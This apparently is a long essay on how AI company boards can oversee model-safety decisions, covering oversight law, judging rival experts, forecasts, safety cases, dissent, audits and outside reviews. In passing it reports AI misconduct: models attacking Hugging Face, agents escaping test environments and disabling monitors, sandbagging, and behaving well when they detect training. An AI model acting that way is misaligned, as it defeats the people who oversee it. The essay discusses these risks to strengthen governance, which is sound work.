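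The directors would first cite section 141(e), since the summary came from the company's own employees and the directors had no reason to distrust it. They would add that the company had a working system for reporting risks. Almost every hard question produces some disagreement, and a board that reopened each one would redo its staff's work. Failing to ask for the memo was at worst careless, and the company's charter probably excuses the directors from paying damages for carelessness.

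The shareholders would answer that the directors can't claim to have relied on the page in good faith while ignoring one of its lines. A dangerous model threatens an AI company as directly as contaminated ice cream threatened Blue Bell, and reading the memo would have taken perhaps twenty minutes. Zurn faulted Boeing's directors for not pressing for more when managers mentioned safety. It would also hurt the directors if the minutes didn't mention the matter. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights Zurn's remark that if the documents a company hands over contain nothing to clear the directors, a court may infer that no such evidence exists.

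The directors have the better case if this happened only once, because a single unread memo looks like inattention, and the shareholders would need facts suggesting that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. The shareholders' chances would improve if the same evaluator had objected to the last six releases and nobody had ever read her memos. Their chances would improve more if the summary had said that she thought the release broke the law.

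If the safety lead had deleted the last line, the directors would be even safer from liability, because they can't consciously ignore a warning they never received. A director who cares only about her own liability therefore has some reason to prefer a shorter summary, but not to go without one, because directors have a duty to have a reporting system.

The law also gives the director a reason to ask about the evaluator's dissent and have the answer recorded. If the safety lead tells her that the evaluator misread the test, and the minutes note that the board was satisfied, she is well protected even if she did not understand his explanation. The evaluator may still get a fairer hearing, because the safety lead has to answer the objection in front of people who could stop the release.

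### Where the duty runs out

Allen himself called an oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. The difficulty is deliberate, because if directors had to pay whenever their company did harm, few sensible people would take the job, and those who did might refuse every risk. As a result, a board can sincerely hold a badly mistaken view of a danger for years without breaching the duty.

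Courts also distinguish between letting a company break the law and letting it take a bad business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. Directors may choose risky strategies, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them afterwards. Food and aircraft safety, however, are matters of legal compliance because regulators set rules for both, as Strine and Zurn emphasised. An AI company's directors could argue that releasing a powerful model is more like Citigroup's investment in mortgages, at least where no law forbids the release.

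The duty also does not exist mainly for the people who get hurt. Zurn called the dead passengers and their families the primary victims of the crashes, but the lawsuit before her was about Boeing's losses, and any damages would go to Boeing.

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, which slightly changes what their directors must aim for. They must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. A director can therefore vote to delay a profitable model without having to show that the delay will pay off financially. But the law lets her decide either way as long as she is informed, has no conflict of interest and reaches a decision that a person of sound judgement could have reached. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors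 strike this balance, so a hospital patient harmed by the model could not.

### What AI rules ask of management

New AI rules may move model safety closer to the ice cream and aircraft cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but many leading developers have signed it. Its eighth commitment covers responsibility for "systemic" risks, its term for the most severe ones. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), a signatory must decide and document who assesses whether its processes for finding, reducing and monitoring these risks are adequate. The company can choose internal or external assessors, but the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. If a company signed the code and its board never received such an assessment, the board would have difficulty defending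 its reporting system.

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't specify who must decide, so a company could leave every release decision to its chief executive alone, provided it described the arrangement accurately.

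Once a company publishes a framework, it must follow it. The fines for a breach are small, so the larger effect may be under Delaware corporate law. A board that knowingly lets staff skip a promised test is now letting the company break the law, and can't easily defend that as a business risk. Directors therefore have a legal reason to find out whether staff ran the promised tests.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a chief executive relies on her staff's analysis to announce that a model is safe, and the analysis contains an error any competent reviewer would have caught. Her sincerity would probably defeat a claim in Delaware that she had failed in her duty of oversight, but in California the company would also have to show that the statement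 was reasonable.

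## How a non-expert can test an expert's conclusion

The law lets a director rely on an expert whose reasoning she can't check, but that is little help when two experts disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them.

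Suppose an AI company's chief executive has two safety leads who disagree about a new model. Karl says it can't break into a well-defended computer network without help, so she can release it. Owen says it can break in without help, and wants her to wait. She has no time to learn the subject and must decide by Friday.

### Arguments and agreement

Goldman separates "esoteric" statements, which only specialists can check, from "exoteric" statements, which anyone can check. "We ran the test 30 times" is exoteric if there is a log. "Our scaffold drew out the model's full ability" is esoteric, and so is most of what Karl and Owen disagree about.

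An executive who can't judge what two experts say can still watch how they argue. If one expert, Owen, has an answer to each of Karl's points and Karl never has an answer to Owen's, Goldman thinks this is some sign that Owen knows more. But Owen's answers might only sound relevant. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign still, because people can practise them, and a safety lead who briefs the board every quarter will have had a lot of practice.

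She might then ask which lead has more colleagues on his side. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that a colleague's agreement with Karl adds nothing if the colleague would have been just as likely to agree had Karl been wrong. Suppose every evaluator who runs his own test is right 80% of the time, and she starts with even odds. Karl's verdict makes the odds 4 to 1 that the model is safe (0.8/0.2). If five colleagues endorse it after reading only his summary, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Now suppose two other colleagues ran separate tests and agree with Owen. Together with Owen's own verdict, theirs multiply the odds of danger by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. Dividing by 4 to account for Karl's verdict leaves odds of 16 to 1 that the model is dangerous, even though six people say it is safe and only three disagree.

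An executive should ask each of the expert's colleagues what they looked at before making up their mind. This won't catch mistakes the colleagues share with the expert because they trained together or use the same tests.

### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since universities award degrees to people who have mastered what their own experts believe. Checking credentials can expose an impostor, but the chief executive presumably checked Karl's and Owen's degrees when she hired them. There is also no licence for judging whether a test drew out a model's full ability, as there is for flying a plane.

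An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published analyses of new cancer drugs. Of those funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the difference doesn't prove the company-funded analyses wrong. Still, if only Karl owned shares in the company and she had no other evidence, Goldman would say she should trust Owen more. In practice both probably own shares, and Owen may want a bigger team. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts she consulted would have it too.

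He thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, because a statement that only specialists can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. Only a specialist can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person is an expert, and can then give some weight to whoever that expert trained or recommends. Karl and Owen may have no such record. If she releases the model and nothing bad happens, that hardly shows Karl was right, and if she delays it, she may never find out whether he was.

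*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more pessimistically, that novices in this position can't reliably reach a better-justified judgement. That may be true of a juror, who has no say in how the witnesses prepare their evidence. A chief executive has to judge, since waiting is also a decision, but she can tell Karl and Owen months beforehand what they will have to write down.

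### Deciding beforehand what a result will mean

Karl and Owen could agree before the test that a model is dangerous if it breaks into more than two of 20 practice networks. They will find this easier while neither knows whose view the results will support. Once the results arrive, the chief executive can apply the rule just by counting the networks the model broke into.

They also need a rule for when to stop testing. Suppose a dangerous model passes an unreliable test 20% of the time. If staff repeat the test after each failure and stop at the first pass, the model has a 49% chance of passing within three tries (1 − 0.8³). When the aim is to draw out a model's abilities, they might agree to continue until two weeks of work raises the score by less than 5%.

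Many companies already set thresholds in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every company policy it had studied the year before used them. But a threshold can be based on the wrong measure. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, each of which developers would cross only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options.

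Perplexity is a precise measure, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that its values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become more dangerous without its perplexity changing. OpenAI also calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

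A company may also change its rules when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the "High" threshold, and during development as well for one at "Critical". But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk didn't rise. Staff under pressure from the rival's launch would have to judge whether overall risk had risen.

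A board should allow some revisions to safety thresholds, since thresholds are sometimes mistaken. It could have staff report the next model's results against both the old threshold and the new one. If the model counts as safe only under the new one, the directors will know that the revision changed the conclusion.

### Scoring Karl and Owen

Forecasts give staff a track record sooner. The chief executive can ask both leads for probabilities and calculate their Brier scores. For each forecast, she subtracts the probability from 1 if the event happened, or from 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The average is the score, and lower is better. Suppose these are their forecasts for the three months after a release:

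| Event | Karl | Owen | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers find a network attack that staff had missed | 20% | 60% | Yes |
| Somebody publishes a way round the model's filters | 40% | 90% | Yes |
| A new scaffold raises the hacking score by a fifth | 10% | 40% | No |
| An AI agent gets onto the internet without permission | 5% | 30% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.253** | **0.105** | |

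Owen did much better. Karl did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25.

Neither lead gains by exaggerating. If Owen believes an event has a 60% chance and says so, he can expect a score of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²). If he says 90% to sound decisive, his expected score worsens to 0.33.

Four events are far too few to rank the two forecasters, though. If the outside testers had found nothing, Karl would have scored 0.103 and Owen 0.155, so one different outcome would have reversed the ranking. She would need dozens of forecasts before she could rely much on the difference.

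She also can't judge experts by their forecasts of the event she cares about most. Suppose Owen puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1% and Karl puts it at 0.1%. After a quiet year, Owen scores 0.0001 and Karl scores 0.000001, which is better because lower scores are better. Karl stays ahead until the first catastrophe, which would take a century on average if Owen is right. Well-known forecasts have the same problem. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he offers the figures only as a rough guide to how big he thinks the problem is. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI causes human extinction at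 about 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If neither event happens in the next few years, a board still couldn't tell from that which of them has better judgement.

The forecasts should therefore cover events that would probably precede a catastrophe and that happen often enough to score. Before escaping human control, a model would probably have to leave its test environment and avoid the monitors, and staff can predict how often each will happen in next month's tests. Someone who predicts those steps well might still misjudge how likely the catastrophe is. Karl could also look less hard for events he had called unlikely, so somebody else should decide whether they happened.

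Without a complete log, executives remember only the forecasts that came true. Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say they worried the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to launch on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. A spokesman said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously. The warning was right, and the executives should have looked into it whoever sent it. But to know how much weight to give the same employees' next warning, the executives would need a record of any earlier ones that proved wrong.

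### Laying out the whole argument

Safety cases show a board how the parts of a conclusion fit together. Safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

Karl's conclusion might look like this as a safety case:

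| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the main ways to attack a network | Two security firms reviewed the list | Attackers won't invent a new way |
| Staff drew out the model's full ability | The last two weeks of work barely raised the score | Nobody will soon build a much better scaffold |
| The model didn't underperform on purpose | Its written reasoning shows no sign of it | It writes down what drives its behaviour |
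| Staff scored the tests correctly | A second team rescored a sample | The sample was typical |
| Customers can't add the missing ability | Staff tried to retrain the model and failed | Customers won't try harder than staff did |

The chief executive can ask about the last column even if she doesn't understand the evidence. She might know, for example, that some customers have far more computing power than the team that tried to retrain the model.

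She can also calculate how likely Karl's whole argument is to hold. If he is 95% sure of each claim, the claims are independent, and his argument needs all five, that chance is 0.95⁵, or 77%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, he would need to be about 99% sure of each claim. The chance that the model is safe may be higher than 77%, since the model may be harmless even if one of the claims is false. The claims may also tend to be true or false together, in which case the chance that all five are true could be as high as 95%.

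Protection is much more reliable when any one of several safeguards is enough to prevent harm. If two independent safeguards each stop 95% of attacks, together they stop 99.75%. OpenAI relies on this idea when it puts several layers of protection around its models. However, the layers have to fail independently, and an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment might also be able to disable the monitor. For each claim in a safety case, a director can ask what else would prevent harm if that claim were false.

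### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new generation of models behaves unpredictably, which makes safety cases harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November OpenAI said it had introduced them.

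Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the documents cover how staff train a model to behave and how they contain and monitor it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague then writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and gives a separate risk estimate, and the training team has to answer it. The research lead or a vice-president for research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert in time. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

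Multiple vetoes help only if the people who hold them would each object in different circumstances. OpenAI's three reviewers are all senior managers who depend on the company's success. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi proposes giving vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

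### When the safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished preparing the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. But the people who worked on the actual safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE presented the work as finished without telling its customer that it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The ministry's project team signed off the work, and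 the company that was supposed to give independent advice raised no effective objection.

A minister with no engineering knowledge could have asked how many hazards were still open. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short and easy to understand, and proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers instead of reassurance. OpenAI's dissent has a similar purpose. But the Nimrod work also had an outside checker, so a company can fill every role in the process and still learn nothing from it. A director could ask what the last five dissents changed. If they changed nothing, either the original arguments were excellent or nobody took the dissents seriously, and she should read one to find out which.

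### Paying people to disagree

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be better to assign two people to opposite sides than to ask one person for a balanced view. Suppose a chief executive plans a limited release of a model. She would release it to everyone if she had strong evidence only of safety, and withhold it if she had strong evidence only of danger. With both or neither, she would keep to her plan. Searching for either kind of evidence costs the searcher $10,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. She can't observe that effort, so she can reward people only according to what she decides.

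Suppose she asks one evaluator to do both searches and pays him a bonus whenever the evidence changes her plan. One search gives him a 40% chance of the bonus. A second raises that to only 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence on both sides would cancel out and leave the plan unchanged. She would have to offer $125,000 to make the second search worth his effort, and if he found evidence on both sides, he would be tempted to hide one side's.

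She could instead hire one advocate for full release and another for withholding the model, and pay a bonus to whichever wins. Each has a 24% chance of winning if he searches (0.4 × 0.6) and no chance if he doesn't, so a bonus of about $42,000 is enough. On average she pays $20,000 in total, compared with $60,000 for the single evaluator.

Krishna and Morgan showed that opposed advisers also help when they already know the facts. But advocates hide whatever hurts their own side, so each must be able to find what the other leaves out. If Karl has the product team's help and Owen works alone, the contest will favour release. When test results are ambiguous, both advocates will overstate them, and the chief executive can't tell who is overstating more.

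She could avoid the bonuses by assigning someone to argue the other side. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people produced more original ideas when they faced someone who really disagreed than someone playing that part. So she should ask Owen to write the case against release, rather than a colleague who privately agrees with Karl.

### Getting dissent to the board

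Owen's objection should be sent to the directors in his own words, with Karl's answer attached. If they merely have access to it, they may never open it. A one-page limit would make Owen choose his best argument, and neither Karl nor the chief executive should be able to edit what he writes.

Staff must also expect to keep their jobs if they raise concerns. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called this a pretext and said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open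 letter to the board, its safety committee and other bodies, the three warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders replied that their investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its findings. The board's committee could read the investigators' file, which would require judgement about people but little technical knowledge. Even if the dismissals were fair, the committee would need to find out whether the remaining staff thought so, since frightened people will write weaker dissents.

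The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2011) offer a useful test for whether criticism counts in their guidance on banks' mathematical models. They called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed, and said it depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were competent but lacked influence. A safety lead who stands to gain from a launch may have both but still have poor incentives.

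The guidance never had the force of law, and regulators now apply it less strictly to smaller banks. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told community banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year. An AI company's board can still use the test by asking, for each dissent, whether the author would lose anything by being critical, knew enough to find a serious fault, and had the power to get it fixed.

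### Directors who understand the evidence

A board can also appoint directors who can judge the evidence themselves. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked at the US government's AI safety institute, joined the board and the committee in September 2026. He wrote that he hoped to provide expertise, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

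Directors like these can narrow the judgement gap. In Karl's safety case, Christiano would know how much a model's written reasoning can reveal about why it behaves as it does. He could also notice that the plan lacked an important test, which a lay director would discover only if somebody had listed it. Staff also have less to gain from a vague reassurance when they know an expert will read their work.

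But the other directors then have to decide how far to trust him, which is Goldman's problem again. They have somewhat better evidence about him than the chief executive has about Karl and Owen, because expert directors don't report to her and have no product to launch. Agreement between Kolter and Christiano is harder to interpret. Both are machine learning researchers, and if Kolter defers to Christiano on alignment, the board has one opinion rather than two. On a question about biological weapons, both may depend on the company's biologists.

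Expert directors may also make their colleagues less careful. A director who would have asked Karl a simple question might keep quiet because she assumes Christiano has already asked it. Christiano still sees what staff choose to show him, and has far less time to study it than they do. The board could reduce this risk by having the other directors put their questions in writing before they hear the experts' views.

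Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His fellow directors could apply the same standard to him. Before each major release, they could ask him for the probability that outside testers will find a serious fault within three months, then compare his forecasts with what the testers find.

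## Checks by people outside the reporting line

Even directors who can read a test result mostly see the results that staff choose to show them. A board can avoid this by having someone who doesn't report to those staff examine the results directly. This can be an internal auditor, who works for the company but reports to the board, or an external reviewer, who works outside the company.

### The third line

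The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, sorts the people who deal with a company's risks into three lines. The first line takes risks as part of its ordinary work, as the staff who train and sell models do. The second line sets limits for the first and monitors its work, which is roughly a safety team's job. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two.

The first two lines can overlap. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how staff carry out the safety framework, which is second-line work, but also approves releases with the chief executive. If the officer applies the framework badly, nobody in either line has the job of telling the directors.

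Jonas Schuett (2024) argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that a third line would fill this gap. Auditors could find risk practices that don't work, inform the board more accurately about the danger, and take complaints from whistleblowers. He called internal audit an obvious first step that might not be enough. Audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether the auditors are skilled enough to spot a bad practice. Gomez and colleagues recount that he also saw that real independence would be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

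Internal audit has existed since the 1930s and is standard at listed companies. Anthropic has presumably had internal auditors for its accounts since its listing, but its safety framework gives them no role.

The evidence that internal audit prevents wrongdoing is encouraging but indirect. Ege (2015), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, found less misconduct by managers at companies with better internal audit, after allowing for the quality of the board and the outside auditor. But honest managers may be more willing to pay for good auditors, which would produce the same pattern.

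### What to audit, and how often

Gomez and colleagues set out the choices an AI company would face. The first is what the auditors should examine:

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous abilities, filters | Quickly, as models and attacks change | High |
| Systems | Logs, access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
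| Governance | Who decides, who can override them, how concerns travel upward | Slowest | Low |

Audits of the model examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. For audits of its systems, a company can hire people who have done similar work in ordinary computer security. Audits of governance are the cheapest and would suit a board that is starting from nothing, but they can miss a useless safety test if the company has excellent rules for escalating concerns.

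The company also has to decide who does the auditing. Using its own employees keeps its secrets within the company, but those employees depend on it for their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but hiring one means more people learn the secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which the company employs a chief auditor who brings in specialists for particular jobs and gives each only the access the job requires.

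Audit frequency matters more here than in most industries. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. Checking every log continuously would cover those releases but burden the safety team, and much of governance changes too rarely to need continuous checks. It makes sense to audit decision rights once a year and the logs far more often.

How much access to give an auditor is the most sensitive choice. An auditor with the policies and organisation charts can confirm that a rule exists, but she needs interviews, incident records and logs, and possibly the code, to learn whether anyone follows it. Each additional kind of access improves the audit but makes a leak more damaging. Companies can limit the damage by having auditors work in a sealed environment or by cutting off their access after a set time. Gomez and colleagues reasoned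 about these options without results from any AI company to test their reasoning against.

### What an auditor can check without redoing the science

Anthropic hadn't noticed the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An ordinary auditor with no knowledge of biology could have found it. If the contractors' unfiltered exchanges made up 1% of all traffic, an auditor who checked 300 random exchanges for the filter's record would have a 95% chance of finding at least one without it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

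She would have to sample from the right list, though. If she had asked the safety team which platforms needed filters, and the team had never thought of the contractors, the list would have left out the contractors' platforms and every platform on it would have passed. Auditors therefore try to get their list from people who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. She could have compiled hers from the bills for computing time.

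The same check might have caught the incident that Anthropic missed in its first search of its security tests. The incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One outside partner had built the tests behind all four incidents, so an auditor could have compared the partner's count of test runs with the number of transcripts searched. Anthropic found the gap while assembling records for METR, so the outside check was useful before METR had read any of them.

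An auditor's reach ends where the evidence needs interpreting:

| An auditor can establish that | A specialist has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| staff ran every test on the plan | the plan covered the main dangers |
| the figure in the board's papers matches the log | the figure means the model is safe |
| the filter ran on all the traffic | the filter catches what it should |
| someone answered the evaluator's dissent in writing | the answer was right |

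### When Anthropic has to call in outsiders

A board needs reviewers who know the field to check the items in the right-hand column. Anthropic's current rules require it to commission an outside review only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model.

The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the redactions are heavy enough, meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The judgement that makes the review compulsory therefore comes from the people whose work the reviewer would examine. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review even when one isn't compulsory, which helps if the trustees know when to ask.

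Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers have to understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well because it has detected that it is being trained. They can't have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. A review team's income, reputation and success also shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it.

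Anthropic's framework entitles outside reviewers to the whole risk report, apart from anything the law requires Anthropic to withhold, and probably to some answers to questions. It does not entitle them to the underlying data. They may publish anything except confidential information.

The review's timing makes it less useful to directors. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have about 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board's own review, and may require this later.

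### METR's reviews of the August report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different access for each. For the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. METR had more access for two earlier reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when it received unredacted text and other internal materials.

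Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

A reviewer with only the document can find a weak step in its argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this easier by dividing its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims. The seventh is that the company has thought of enough of the threats. But nobody can tell from the document whether it leaves out an incident.

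The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It was part of an eleven-week investigation in which METR staff interviewed employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

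If that means the framework's threshold for automated AI research, the disagreement matters because an outside review could have been mandatory rather than voluntary. The threshold depends partly on whether progress in AI has doubled and whether AI's own work plausibly explains much of the increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, the best estimate is just short of doubling, but the interval includes values above and below it. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but on other projects, read her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the line, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI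 in 2027*.

### What a board can infer from agreement

How much a director can rely on METR's agreement that the risk is low depends on whether METR would have disagreed had Anthropic been wrong. The same was true of the colleagues who endorsed Karl's verdict. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that Anthropic's "low" is right, and that a reviewer would endorse a correct "low" 90% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the report might also endorse a mistaken "low" 70% of the time, because the mistake lies in data he hasn't seen. His agreement would raise her confidence to 84%. A reviewer with the data might endorse a mistaken "low" only 30% of the time, so his agreement would raise her confidence to 92%. METR's November agreement should therefore count for more than its October one.

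Criticism of the method deserves at least as much attention, because it will still apply when the models change. METR (2026) had already criticised the February report's argument in May. A board can accept a correct answer from a weak argument once, but staff will probably reuse the argument on a more capable model, for which the answer may be wrong. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of that report after the review, so criticism can lead to corrections. A director could ask which corrections carried over to the next report.

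She should also check how recent the reviewed models are. The November review covered models from 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. By the time it was published, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, which the review's "low" rating doesn't cover.

The directors can decide how to act without settling who is right about the threshold. They can ask what the company would do differently if it had crossed the threshold, and how burdensome that would be. If the main consequence is another outside review, they lose little by acting as though METR is right. Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.6 when it prepared the report that a model above the threshold would have needed.

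Outsiders have less evidence than the board. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions but removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the removed details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

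That worry is reasonable, but METR itself said that much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations and that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal (according to uncutnews.ch's German reprint of its text, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Directors can see the hidden evidence, but most would still need METR to explain it, preferably without Anthropic's managers in the room.

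### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how independence affects reviewers comes from factory audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many of its polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. At those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff returned to a sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more. The other 240 plants carried on as before, and the researchers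 measured pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one because it changed who hired them and whether anyone would check their work.

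The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They had reason to, because the regulator could shut a plant down.

The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements contributed most. It does show that the audit requirement alone achieved little. Simply checking more often may also achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors found more violations, but they got no better at finding the extreme polluters, and average pollution didn't fall significantly.

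### How far this carries over to AI

A dishonest pollution auditor in Gujarat could be caught because a second person measuring the same chimney with the same instrument should get about the same reading. There is no agreed instrument for measuring AI systems. METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of attempts, and a reviewer could have defended reporting any of them.

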